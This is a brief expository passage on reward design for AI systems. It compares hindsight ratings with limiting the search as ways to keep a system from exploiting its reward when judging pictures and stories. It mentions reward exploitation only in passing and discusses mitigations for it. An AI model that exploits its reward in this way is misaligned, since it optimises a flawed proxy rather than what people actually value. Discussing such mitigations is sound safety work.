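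Hindsight ratings are less likely to shift exploitation elsewhere, because they bring the reward closer to what people value later. They are the best choice when the outcome arrives quickly and someone can check it. It may take months to learn whether people still value a picture or a story, and nobody can simulate the answer convincingly. Limiting the search is safer in those cases, though it excludes some pictures and stories that people would have come to love.
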